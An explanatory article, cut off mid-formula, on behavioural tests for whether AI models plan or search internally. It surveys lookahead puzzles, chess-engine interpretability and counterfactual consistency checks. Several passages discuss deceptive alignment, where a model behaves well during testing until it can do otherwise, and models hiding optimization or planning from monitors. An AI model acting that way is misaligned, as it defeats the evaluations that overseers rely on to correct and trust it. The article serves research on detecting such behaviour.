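# Behavioural tests for planning in AI models, and how models could evade them

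## What does it mean for a model to plan, and why would anyone want proof that it does not?

In a behavioural test for planning, a tester gives an AI model a problem and infers from its answer whether it worked out a course of action before it acted. The tester does not see the computation in between. Researchers have built such tests from puzzles that need several moves of lookahead, from problems altered so that the best answer changes, and from measurements of how much a model improves when it has more time to compute. These tests matter for AI safety because some researchers think that a model that searches through possible plans could end up pursuing a goal that nobody gave it. One way to avoid that danger would be to build models that can be proven not to search.

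### What a tester can see

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic governed by millions or billions of numbers called weights. Developers choose a measure of success and a learning algorithm, usually gradient descent. The algorithm, not a programmer, sets the weights by making many small changes, each in a direction that improves the score. After training, the developers know what they rewarded but not what procedure the network uses to score well.

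A forward pass is one run of an input through the network. A language model produces text in tokens (words or pieces of words) and needs one forward pass for each token. Many models write a chain of thought, or reasoning text, before the answer. Each token of this text also requires a forward pass, and the model can then read what it has written.

A black-box test uses only a model's inputs and outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights and its activations (the numbers the network computes between input and output). Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe black-box access as typical of most current third-party evaluations. They class access to the chain of thought as "gray-box" because it goes beyond what a standard interface shows, but the chain of thought is still text that the model produced.

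*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out two advantages of black-box tests. An auditor can try any input, including situations that have not yet arisen in use, and can keep the same test when developers change the model's architecture, because the test does not depend on the model's inner workings. That is a weakness when the inner workings are what the auditor is asking about. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues, by contrast, that many evaluation techniques need the weights, the activations or the ability to train the model further.

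### Four ways through a maze

Suppose a network steers a robot through a maze by outputting one turn at each junction. It has trained on this maze and reaches the exit every time. At least four different internal processes could produce this behaviour.

Training may have stored a fixed route in the network's weights, such as "left at the first junction, right at the second". The network then makes each turn when the robot reaches that junction, so if someone moves a wall into the route, the robot drives into it.

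Instead of planning, a model may use a heuristic, a learned rule that maps a situation to an action without comparing alternative futures. For example, the rule "keep a hand on the right-hand wall" will get a walker out of many mazes, including unfamiliar ones, and the walker doesn't have to predict what lies around the next corner.

A network has a plan when it represents a sequence of future actions before it takes them. At the entrance to a maze, for example, its activations would already encode the third and fourth turns. A network can have a plan without deliberating. It could copy a whole route from memory into its activations, and that route would be both a plan and a stored answer.

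A network that searches does more than that. It generates several possible plans, estimates their outcomes and chooses the best. In the maze, it would consider a left-hand and a right-hand route, work out that the left one ends at a wall, and take the right one. Internal search is search that happens in the network's own computation, with no written trace. A camera above the maze would record the same drive in all four cases.

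Research on language models often uses "planning" to mean only having a plan, not searching for one. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because "accountant" follows. Inside the 14-billion-parameter model they found features, patterns of activation with a recognisable meaning, that stood for "accountant" and pushed the model towards "an". When they set those features to zero, the model did worse on the sentences that needed "an".

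One definition of latent planning requires an internal representation that causes the model to produce both the later word and a context that fits it. Being able to read the later word from the activations is not enough, because an observer could do the same with a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, which does no planning. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) similarly requires that the model encode the future token and that this encoding causally influence the token. Neither definition requires the model to compare alternatives such as "accountant" and "bookkeeper", so a model can meet both with a very short plan and no search.

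Evidence from a much smaller system comes closer to showing search. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. They examined a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a concept in the network's activations, to recover the routes along which the network was going to push the boxes. In some levels, the network first represented a route that looked promising but would not work, then replaced it with a longer one that would. When the researchers altered these representations, the network's moves changed to match.

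Bush and colleagues compare the learned procedure to a search that runs forward from the boxes and backward from the targets in parallel. Their evidence for this resemblance is qualitative, and weaker than their evidence that the plans exist and steer the moves. Still, whatever planning algorithm the network has came from ordinary training, because nobody built one into it.

### Why learned search might pursue the wrong goal

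The worry predates this evidence. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" for elements, such as outputs, strategies or plans, that score well on an objective the system explicitly represents. Training is an optimizer in this sense, because it searches through possible weights. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that is itself an optimizer, with an objective of its own. ("Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta", below rather than above.) A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because only its designer did any searching.

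One reason training could produce a model that plans is compression. A general method for finding paths has a shorter description than a list of every turn in a long maze, so a training process that favours simple solutions might arrive at the general method even if it trains the network on only one maze.

Hubinger and colleagues also give an argument from variety, with a small model behind it. Take an environment with N different situations, each of which needs its own policy. Let P be the total optimization that training can supply, in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Let x be the bits of search that the trained model carries out for itself in each situation, and f(x) the bits that training must spend to build a model capable of it. Training has to spread what is left over all N situations, so each situation receives

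(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in total. As N grows, training's share per situation shrinks towards nothing, while the model can spend its x bits afresh every time. If f is smooth and rises more and more steeply, the best x lies where f′(x) = N, provided that training can afford it. More variety therefore makes it worth building in more search. The paper itself calls this a toy model with questionable assumptions, and it lists forces that push the other way. Search costs computation on every run, so a penalty on running time should favour ready-made heuristics, and a game like tic-tac-toe needs nothing more than simple rules.

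The danger in search comes from how training selects models. Training scores a model's outputs, not the objective the model used to choose them, so any objective that leads to good outputs on the training examples will survive. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching a door, in mazes where all the doors are red. An agent that pursues "reach something red" would earn the same reward in these mazes as one that pursues "reach a door". In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, an agent following a stored route would fail, but an agent that searches for red things would competently navigate to a red object instead of a door.

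The wrong objective may be more likely than the intended one, because many objectives fit any given set of training examples and some of them take less computation. The paper's example is human evolution. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child with an aversion to pain avoids the injury without that reasoning. In the worst case, which the paper calls deceptive alignment, a model understands enough about training to behave as its trainers want until it is in a position to do otherwise, so its good behaviour during testing would be part of the deception.

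These arguments were theoretical, and the paper said that the systems of its day did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers. It also conceded in a footnote that nobody knew whether search was necessary, or sufficient, for a system to have a coherent objective. If search is not necessary, a model with no internal search could still pursue a bad goal.

### The case for verifying absence

Developers can respond either by trying to make the internal objective the right one or by trying to build a model that has none. Hubinger and colleagues mention the second approach as a possible way around the whole problem. Hubinger's later *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes "microscope AI", a scheme that depends on it. Developers train a purely predictive model and use transparency tools, methods for reading a network's internals, to check that it performs no optimization.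 If they see any, they stop. Otherwise, people study what the model has learned about the data and make the decisions themselves. A rule that restricted planning agents would need a similar check that an outsider could carry out.

The same work raises two doubts about its own scheme. First, a model that can answer "what is the best action for this agent in this state?" probably has to optimize to produce the answer, so a useful model of the world that contains no optimization may not exist. Second, the tools have to catch optimization before the model can hide it.

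A ban on internal search could also make models less capable. Hubinger and colleagues observe that the best programs for chess and Go used explicit tree search, and they doubt that heuristics alone could do as well. However, programmers hard-coded that search and chose its objective. Developers who need search could likewise keep it outside the network, which might also make training less likely to produce search inside it.

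### Mechanism and effect

Planning can be defined by a mechanism or by its effect, foresight in behaviour. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) note that many definitions require a mechanism called explicit lookahead, in which a system uses a model of its environment to consider possible futures. They ask whether a definition should exclude a network that has learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly. They preferred what they call a behaviourist approach, and their experiments measured planning by effects such as success in unfamiliar situations and gains from extra thinking time. This is sensible for an engineer who wants an agent that solves puzzles.

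Behavioural testing does not work for a legal claim that a model does no internal search, because the claim is about which computation takes place. Hubinger and colleagues state that being an optimizer is a property of a system's internal structure, not of its input-output behaviour. Suppose a planner filled in a table with one entry for every possible maze. The table would then match the planner on every input without searching. For any realistic range of mazes the table would be impossibly large, so success on many new problems is still some evidence of search. But inferring the mechanism from that success requires an argument about what else could have produced the behaviour.

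A network may also search without its behaviour showing it, because the search is too shallow to help or arrives at the move a heuristic would have chosen anyway. Hanna and Ameisen found something similar with plans rather than search. Their 4- and 8-billion-parameter models chose "an" less reliably than the largest one, so a tester who saw only the articles would have found weaker signs of planning. Yet these models contained features for the planned word, though fewer were active when the models failed, and multiplying those features by five sharply improved their performance. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) raises the general question of whether models form representations of future outputs that shape the text while remaining "entirely invisible to behavioral evaluation".

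Hubinger defended the emphasis on mechanism in an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. He said that behaviour on the training examples cannot distinguish a model that optimizes internally from a bundle of heuristics that produces the same results, though the two may act very differently elsewhere. The host, Daniel Filan, objected that gradient descent selects mostly on behaviour and that researchers can say little about internals, so claims about behaviour should be easier to support. Hubinger agreed that selection is mostly on behaviour, but replied that when two models behave identically, only a difference in their internals can explain why they later diverge. Both points seem right. Outsiders can measure behaviour, but they would need to know the mechanism to predict what a model will do in situations nobody has tested.

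The mechanism itself is also not sharply defined. NicholasKees and janus (2022) observe in *Searching for Search* that most people would count standard tree-search algorithms as search but disagree about natural selection. People often search over constraints rather than whole solutions. For example, someone planning a long journey knows that it will involve a flight before considering any particular route. A network that searched this way might never represent two complete plans at once, so an inspector looking for a list of candidate plans would miss the search. Anyone making a legal claim of "no internal search" would have to specify which of these processes it covers.

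### Search in writing and search in the network

A language model can also search in its chain of thought, by writing out one route, noting that it is blocked, and trying another. The comparison happens in the text, and each forward pass may do no more than continue that text sensibly. Whether a model writes out a search therefore doesn't show whether it also searches internally. Hanna and Ameisen consider unwritten planning a safety concern in its own right, because it could let a model scheme without alerting those who monitor it.

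There is some reason to expect a language model to search less within a forward pass than in the text it writes. NicholasKees and janus explain that in a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones during a forward pass, which produces a single prediction, so the number of layers limits how many steps can run in sequence. If a search needs the same subroutine several times, training has to build a separate copy in several layers. This rules out long, explicit tree searches, but not short ones or ones that work on a compressed version of the problem. Writing allows more sequential steps, because each new token starts another pass that can build on the text so far. The Sokoban network that Bush and colleagues studied is better suited to repeating a subroutine than a transformer is, because it runs the same layers three times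 for every move.

A tester who wants to learn about internal search therefore has to make the model answer without writing anything first. A claim of "no internal search" could still be true of a model that searches at length in its chain of thought.

The word "pass" is ambiguous in tests for planning. It can mean that a model solved a lookahead puzzle or that, like an athlete passing a drugs test, it showed nothing suspicious. These are opposite outcomes, so it is safer to use "signs of planning" for results that planning would help to explain, and "clean result" for one that shows no such sign. A model may still have planned even if its result is clean.

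## Can puzzles that need several moves of lookahead show that a model plans?

A lookahead puzzle is one in which the right first move depends on what will happen several moves later. If a model solves many such puzzles, and no method simpler than lookahead would have solved them, it probably represented some of the later moves before it acted. Simpler methods are hard to rule out. Puzzle designers try to block them, but recent studies suggest that they often miss at least one.

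### How to build a lookahead puzzle

For a puzzle to test lookahead, the move that looks best at first must turn out badly. In a maze, a tester might build a corridor that leads straight towards the exit but is walled off just before it, so that a model following the rule "head for the exit" gets stuck. In chess puzzles, the player often has to sacrifice a piece, which looks like a blunder to anyone who only counts pieces, to deliver checkmate a turn or two later.

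The tester also needs to control how many moves ahead the trap lies, because a score that falls as the depth increases is more informative than a single average. The tester must also know how often a model would succeed by guessing.

A small graph, a set of points called nodes joined by one-way links, illustrates these quantities. Three links lead out of the starting node S, three more lead out of each node they reach, and so on for four steps. The number of routes triples with each step, from 3 after the first to 81 after the fourth. In general, b choices at each of d steps give b^d routes. If only one of the 81 routes ends at the goal, a player who chooses at random will find it about 1.2% of the time. But if the tester scores only the first step, guessing succeeds a third of the time.

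The number of possible move sequences grows much faster in real games. A chess position has roughly 30 legal moves on average, according to *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024). Counting each player's turn as one move, that gives about 27,000 sequences three moves ahead and about 24 million five moves ahead.

A solver does not have to examine all these routes. If the model receives the graph as a list of links, it can start at the goal, look up the one link that leads into it, then the one link that leads into that node, and so on, reaching S after four lookups. It then has a plan but has not searched, because it never compared two routes. b^d measures the work only for a solver that starts at S and tries every route.

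### Path-star graphs

*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) introduced a simpler graph, the path-star graph, which many researchers have since used. It has a central node with k arms that never branch. The model receives the links in shuffled order, along with the central node and the node at the end of one arm, and has to give the path from the centre to that end node.

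Suppose the centre is node 7 and the arms run 7–2–9–4, 7–5–1–8 and 7–3–6–0. If the goal is 8, the first move must be to 5. The model can tell that only by following the links from 7 to 8, or back from 8, because the three links that leave node 7 look equally good. Lengthening the arms doesn't change the number of routes, k, so the tester can require more lookahead without changing the chance of a correct guess.

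After the first step the puzzle is trivial, because each node has only one link leading onwards. Developers usually train a language model to predict each token from the correct tokens before it, a method called teacher forcing. On a path-star graph, this lets the model predict every node except the first by copying the next link. Bachmann and Nagarajan named this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from people around it. They tested whether a trained model would follow whichever arm it had started on, even one that did not end at the goal, and concluded that the model had learned the shortcut. The shortcut also removed most of the training signal that could have taught the model to choose the first step.

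A model that guesses the first node and copies the rest gets one path in k right. In the version of the task that *The Factorization Curse* (2024) uses, that amounts to 50%, so a score of 50% there is no sign of planning. More generally, if a model solves a fraction s of the problems and guesses the others, its expected score is

s + (1 − s)/k.

With five arms, a score of 60% would mean that the model solves half the problems.

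The early failures prompted a debate about whether next-token prediction can teach planning at all, but transformers can learn the task with other training methods. *The Factorization Curse* reports that a model solved it reliably after training to predict tokens in many different orders. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports a solve rate close to 100% on every graph tested. The failures are therefore better evidence about training than about what such networks can compute. Success also doesn't require much. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) observes that a model which can look ahead to the ends of the arms only has to find the one that matches the goal.

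The most useful variant for studying internal search asks only for the first node. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) uses this variant and trains models on final answers without showing them any intermediate steps. It avoids reinforcement learning because a model trained that way could write its reasoning down. Since the model has no text to work in and no easy later steps inflate its score, accuracy above 1/k is evidence of how many links the network can trace internally. It doesn't show that the model compares arms, because tracing one arm back from the goal is enough to find the first node.

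### SokoBench

Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026) designed the puzzles in *SokoBench* to leave almost no choice. The puzzles follow the rules of Sokoban, the box-pushing game, but each map is a single corridor with the player at one end, the goal at the other and one box in between. The only solution is to keep moving in the same direction. The 80 maps covered corridor lengths from 5 to 100 in steps of 5, each in four orientations. Three reasoning models released in 2025 (DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss 120B) attempted every map eight times. They had to write out the full list of moves, and one move too many or too few counted as a failure.

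Accuracy dropped once the solution needed more than about 25 moves, and in the longest corridors the models failed almost completely. The paper's abstract suggests "a fundamental constraint on forward planning capacity". In the body of the paper, however, Monti and colleagues blame most of the errors on counting. If a model has a probability p of losing count at each square, its chance of solving a corridor of length ℓ is about

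(1 − p)^ℓ.

An error rate of 2% per square would produce success rates of about 60% at length 25, 36% at length 50 and 13% at length 100. Small errors can therefore accumulate into a steep decline with depth, even if the model's method is correct.

A second experiment supports this explanation. Monti and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a conventional planning program, so the model only had to describe the map in a formal language and the program worked out the moves. Results improved only modestly. Only seven of 320 attempts contained a syntax error. Most failures came from well-formed descriptions that got the map wrong, typically its length. These could not have been planning failures, because the program did the planning.

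A low score on the corridors is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot plan. A high score would also be weak evidence of planning, because a model could solve every map by following the rule "push until the box is home". Monti and colleagues treat the corridors mainly as a sanity check and intend to add obstacles, branches and dead ends.

### Shortest plans in Blocksworld

In Blocksworld, a standard problem in planning research, a solver moves blocks one at a time to turn one set of towers into another. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* that the puzzle has the structure of a path-star graph, with the table as the centre and each tower as an arm. The model receives facts such as "b34 is on b3" in shuffled order and must work out the towers from them.

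They asked whether a model finds the shortest plan, which they could calculate exactly. Removing a block that covers a goal block takes two actions, one to lift it and one to put it on the table. Each goal block after the lowest takes two more, to pick it up and stack it. With n goal blocks, the shortest plan has

2 × (number of covering blocks) + 2 × (n − 1)

actions. One of their easiest problems asks for block b3 on top of b16. Seven blocks cover b3 and three cover b16, so the shortest plan has 2 × 10 + 2 = 22 actions.

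Gemini 3 Pro, which could reason at length before answering, attempted the problems, as did two conventional planning programs limited to 60 seconds per problem. One program, A*, guarantees the shortest plan if it finishes, but it solved almost none of them. The other, LAMA, accepts longer plans to find one sooner.

| Problem set | What increases | Problems | Valid plans from Gemini 3 Pro | Of these, shortest possible | Solved by LAMA |
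|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High Towers | Height, with one goal block | 48 | 13 | 13 | 2 |
| Harvest | Number of towers, one goal block in each | 43 | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| Interleaved Harvest | Number of towers, two goal blocks in each | 50 | 18 | 5 | 10 |
| Grand Challenge | Height, towers and goal blocks together | 33 | 16 | 16 | 7 |

According to the abstract, language models track the shortest possible plan with "near-perfect precision". That is true of many of the plans the model completed, but the model failed on more than half of the problems in every set. (For Interleaved Harvest, the main text gives a success rate of about 58%, but the appendix lists only 18 valid plans out of 50.) Even so, some of its successes are impressive. It found the 766-step plan for a problem with 104 towers, far beyond the point where both programs had given up.

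But a program can find a shortest plan without searching. When each tower holds at most one goal block, a simple recipe always produces one: find the next goal block, move everything above it to the table, put the goal block in place, and repeat. The conventional programs ran out of time because they used general search, whereas a short program following the recipe would finish almost at once.

Two findings suggest that Gemini 3 Pro followed something like this recipe. On the problems it solved, it used about 47 tokens of reasoning for each step of the shortest plan, whatever the size of the problem. A search through alternatives would normally need more tokens per step as problems grew, because the alternatives multiply. When two goal blocks shared a tower, the recipe no longer gave the shortest plan, and the model's valid plans were typically 25–35% longer than necessary. Bohnet and colleagues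 conclude that it fell back on a less efficient way of clearing the towers.

They also rewrote the problems as abstract graphs, with no mention of blocks or tables, to see whether the model depended on familiar vocabulary. It still found the shortest plan in 14 of the 33 Grand Challenge problems, including several that it had failed in the Blocksworld version. This makes it less likely that the model was relying on remembered phrases about stacking, but it could still have been following the recipe, which works just as well on the graph. Bohnet and colleagues believe that the model simulates the moves step by step in its written reasoning, but they cannot rule out that it repeatedly applies a pattern. Their evidence is limited to what the model does in text, and they saw only summaries of that text.

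### Four-in-a-row

Games with an opponent are harder to win by following a fixed procedure, because the right move depends on the opponent's replies. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) used such a game to test whether models that write out a search also act on it. Two players take turns placing pieces on any empty square of a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The researchers chose this game over chess because it is less common online, so a model is less likely to have memorised good play.

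Twenty-seven models played 1,404 games against each other. Complete reasoning was available for fourteen of the models, which yielded 9,696 texts. The researchers used GPT-5 to turn each text into a search tree, which records the moves the model considered, the replies it expected, its answers to those replies, and so on. They checked a sample of these trees against trees extracted by hand.

The models did not look far ahead. Their average maximum depth was 1.78 moves, and even the deepest-searching model averaged 3.48. An earlier study estimated that human players of the same game look 4 to 6 moves ahead. The comparison is loose, because the human figure came from fitting a statistical model to people's moves, not from reading their reasoning. Models with bigger search trees won more often, and GPT-OSS-120B played better with a larger reasoning budget. The advantage came from considering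 more first moves. Among models that considered the same number of first moves, greater depth did not predict more wins (p = 0.82).

Chen and colleagues then tested several formulas for predicting a model's move from its tree. Each formula relies on a score h(s) for a position s, based on features such as pieces near the centre and unblocked rows of two or three. The most general formula gives a position the value

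V(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ × best V(s′),

where s′ stands for the positions that follow s in the tree. "Best" means the highest value when the model is to move and the lowest when its opponent is. At the end of a branch, V(s) is simply h(s). If γ is 1, the choice depends entirely on the ends of the branches, as in a full lookahead search. If γ is 0, it depends only on how the board looks straight after the first move, which the researchers call myopic.

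For every model, the best fit had γ close to zero. When the myopic and full-search formulas predicted different moves, the myopic formula was right 1,236 times and the full-search formula 512 times. The earlier study had found the opposite in people.

The researchers also edited the reasoning of three models and let them choose again. When they deleted the conclusion and everything about the chosen move, the models changed their move in 32.0%, 38.8% and 60.2% of turns. When they instead deleted the longest discussion of a rejected move, the models changed their move in at most 1.2% of turns. So the written reasoning affected the decision. But restoring only the passages about the chosen move and its immediate consequences lowered the rates to 4.1%, 2.5% and 4.5%. Restoring the deeper passages as well made hardly any further difference.

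"Myopic" needs some qualification here, because recognising a pattern can replace a step of lookahead. A player who notices an opponent's unblocked row of three has detected a loss one move away without simulating it. The score h(s) includes this sort of feature, and the models that gave more weight to the opponent's threats won more games. The editing experiment also cannot rule out lookahead inside the forward passes, because a model that reads a shortened text can still compute further moves before it answers. Even so, the study undermines the assumptions that a reasoning model must have looked far ahead if it wins and that it must be using the long sequences of moves it writes out.

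### Strong chess without a search program

Chess allows a more direct test of whether solving a puzzle requires search, because researchers can remove the search program from a chess engine and see how well it still plays. An engine usually combines a network that judges positions with a program that uses those judgements to explore sequences of moves. Ruoss and colleagues trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to play without such a program. They took positions from 10 million human games and used Stockfish 16, a leading engine that does search, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. The network learned from the resulting 15.3 billion estimates. During a game, it rates every legal move separately, and ordinary code picks the one with the highest rating.

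The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, but only 2299 against other chess programs. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, each requiring the entire winning sequence. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions had appeared in its training data, so memorised positions cannot explain the result.

For comparison, Ruoss and colleagues tested two other engines, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, with and without the search program that both normally use. The search versions ran 400 simulations.

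| Player | Search program | Puzzles solved | Rating in a tournament between the engines |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, move-choosing network alone | No | 56.1% | 1777 |
| AlphaZero | Yes | 95.6% | 2470 |
| Leela, move-choosing network alone | No | 88.6% | 2292 |
| Leela | Yes | 99.6% | 2858 |
| Transformer of Ruoss and colleagues | No | 95.4% | 2299 |

Search helped both older engines a great deal. Yet a tester with only the puzzle scores could not have distinguished AlphaZero with search from a transformer without it. Full games separated the two better.

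Ruoss and colleagues call their approach amortized planning. Stockfish did the computationally intensive search in advance, and training compressed an approximation of its results into the network's weights. This is a realistic counterpart to the imaginary planner that fills in a table of answers for every maze, except that the network also handles positions Stockfish never evaluated for it. The experiment does not settle how the network does this, because removing the external program rules out only search outside the network.

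### What happens inside Leela

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined the internals of the neural network that chooses moves in Leela, a chess engine. The network takes in a board and produces a probability for every legal move in one forward pass. The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and removed those that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve, to exclude positions where simple heuristics might be enough. They also removed those that Leela itself got wrong, which left about 22,500.

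They then looked for signs of the third move, the player's next turn after the opponent's reply. In one experiment, they ran the network on a puzzle but replaced the activations for a single square with activations from a slightly different board. When they did this for the square where the third move would land, the probability the network gave to the correct first move dropped sharply, by an amount equivalent to a fall from 50% to 13%. Replacing activations on unrelated squares had a much smaller effect. They also trained a probe that identified the third move from the activations with 92% accuracy, compared with only 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

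A third experiment traced how the information travelled. Transformers pass information between parts of their input through components called attention heads, and one head in Leela often carried it from the third move's landing square to the first move's. When the researchers set the one number controlling this connection to zero, leaving about 1.5 million others unchanged, the network's confidence in the right move fell substantially in more than a tenth of the puzzles.

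So Leela's network has plans that influence its moves, but whether it searches is less clear. Jenner and colleagues say they looked at one line of play and did not test whether the network compares several, which is what "one might call *search*". *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) investigated this with 609 further puzzles that have an alternative line. Disrupting the squares that mattered to one line often made the network choose the other, as we would expect if it considers both. This is better evidence of search, but it does not show that the network estimates the outcome of each line and chooses the better one.

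Cruz also found traces of moves up to the seventh, though a probe could identify the seventh move only with low accuracy. The results varied greatly with the type of puzzle. The attention head just described mattered most when the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, as in many sacrifices, and much less in other positions. This variation looks more like the product of several specialised mechanisms than of one general search procedure. The distinction between search and heuristics may therefore be less sharp in real networks than in theory.

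A wrong answer also does not show that this network failed to look ahead. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would have chosen if it had stopped at each successive layer. They collected 8,648 difficult puzzles in which an intermediate layer favoured the correct move but the final output did not. On these puzzles, the network showed the same signs of lookahead that Jenner and colleagues had found in solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead.

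Sandmann and colleagues suspected that, in the network's last layers, a learned preference for safe play overrode the solution. When they adjusted the activations to weaken that preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. A tester who looked only at the moves would have recorded thousands of failures to look ahead, even though the network had often represented the winning continuation before playing a different move.

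### Designs that rule out more heuristics

A model could score high on these puzzles by looking ahead internally or by using refined heuristics, because training can turn the results of lookahead into heuristics. This may have happened with training on evaluations from the chess engine Stockfish. A tester can still make heuristics a less likely explanation by varying the problems so much that the heuristics needed to solve them would be implausibly elaborate.

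Testers can screen out puzzles that simpler heuristics can solve, as Jenner and colleagues did with the weaker version of Leela. A tester with only black-box access can try each puzzle on a set of simple rules and small models, and keep only those that none of them solve. A stronger model may still solve the remaining puzzles with better heuristics rather than by planning.

It also helps to vary depth and breadth separately. Longer arms on a path-star graph require more tracing without changing the guessing rate, and a model that has only learned the patterns of three-step arms should fail on six-step ones. Extra arms make it more work to try every route from the centre, but they do not lengthen the route back from the goal. If accuracy falls as the number of arms grows, even after correcting for guessing, that is some evidence that the model works forwards through the alternatives, though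 a longer list of links also makes each lookup harder.

A better test doesn't name the goal. Suppose that each node is worth some points and the model has to choose the arm with the highest total. Tracing back from the end no longer helps, because every arm is a candidate. Take three arms worth 3, 1, 1 and 1, 1, 5 and 2, 3, 4. A model that chooses the most valuable first node takes the first arm and gets 5 points. A model that chooses the arm with the largest single number takes the second and gets 7. The third arm is worth 9, and a model that reliably chooses it across thousands of such graphs, with only its first step as output, has probably estimated and compared the totals, which is close to the definition of search. But each decoy eliminates only a rule that the tester thought of. For example, choosing the arm whose final two nodes have the highest total also gives the right answer here,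 so the tester would need other graphs where that rule fails.

Jenner and colleagues also used their weaker network in a way that suggests a different type of test. They made many small changes to each board, such as adding or removing a piece, and kept those that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network's. A heuristic based on the general look of a position should be mostly unaffected by such a change, but a model that looks ahead should respond when the altered detail matters several moves later.

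## Does the model's answer change when, and only when, the best plan changes?

In a counterfactual consistency check, a tester gives a model two versions of a problem that differ in one fact. A model that plans should change its answer if the new fact changes the best plan, and otherwise keep it.

Suppose a maze has two routes to the exit, an 8-step route that starts on the left and a 10-step route that starts on the right. The model should turn left. If the tester blocks the left route with a wall at its sixth step, the model should turn right instead. If the wall blocks a side passage that neither route uses, the model should still turn left. The wall has to be some distance from the entrance, because a model with the rule "turn away from walls" would react to a nearby one without looking ahead.

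### Two error rates

A model can ignore a change that matters or react to one that doesn't, and the tester should count these errors separately:

miss rate = (pairs in which the best plan changed but the answer did not) / (all pairs in which the best plan changed)

false-change rate = (pairs in which the answer changed but the best plan did not) / (all pairs in which the best plan stayed the same)

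Neither the miss rate nor the false-change rate is informative alone, because a trivial rule can bring either one to zero. A model that always turns left never makes a false change, but it misses every relevant one. A model that switches direction whenever the text mentions a new wall has a miss rate of zero and a false-change rate of 100%. Combining pairs with relevant and irrelevant changes into one accuracy score can hide these failures. If 80 out of 100 pairs contain a relevant change, a model that always switches scores 80%.

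Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the tester should also give the model the unchanged problem several times. If the model switches between left and right in 10% of these repeats, a false-change rate of 10% does not suggest that it reacted to the edit. When there are more than two possible answers, the tester must also check that the new answer is the right one.

The wording of an edit can give away whether it matters. To prevent this, a tester can use the same sentence in both roles. "The door at the end of room 3 is locked" changes the best plan on a map where the best route runs through room 3 and is irrelevant on a map where it doesn't. No rule about the sentence alone can handle both. (Renaming the rooms is another change that should make no difference, though testers use it mainly to catch memorised puzzles.)

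### Rats and levers

Psychologists developed tests like these for animals. Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues adapted them for language models in *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* (2023), and trace them to Edward Tolman. Rodents that had explored a maze without reward could quickly find the shortest route to food once it appeared. This is called latent learning, because the animals had learned the layout before they had any use for it. In later experiments, researchers closed a familiar path or opened a new one to see whether an animal would find the detour or the shortcut.

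Outcome devaluation is a more tightly controlled version, described in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015). An animal learns that two levers deliver pellets of different flavours. The experimenter then makes one flavour unattractive, for example by pairing it with illness away from the levers. Finally, the animal gets access to both levers, but neither delivers food. If it avoids the lever that used to deliver the unattractive flavour, it must know which lever leads to which food, because it has never fallen ill after pressing a lever and gets no feedback during the test. The other lever controls for a general loss of appetite.

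Animals usually pass this test early in training. After long practice, under some conditions, they keep pressing both levers even when the best plan has changed. The test therefore shows how an animal is currently solving a particular problem, but not whether it can plan at all. Testers of language models should also withhold feedback, since a model told that its last answer was wrong can switch answers without working out why.

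### Three learners and two swaps

To see what a correct change of answer proves, it helps to compare three kinds of learner on a small map:

state 1 → state 3 → state 5 (reward 10)

state 2 → state 4 → state 6 (reward 1)

Each learner first travels both routes in full and comes to prefer starting from state 1. The experimenter then changes something, which the learner experiences only from states 3 and 4 onwards. Finally, the learner must choose again between states 1 and 2. Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) used this kind of design with people in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*.

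The experimenter can swap the rewards, so that state 5 is worth 1 and state 6 is worth 10. Or the experimenter can keep the rewards and swap the transitions, so that state 3 leads to state 6 and state 4 leads to state 5. Either swap makes state 2 the better start, by 10 to 1.

The simplest learner stores one number for each choice, the reward it has come to expect. After each attempt it moves this value V towards the reward r that it received:

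V ← V + α(r − V),

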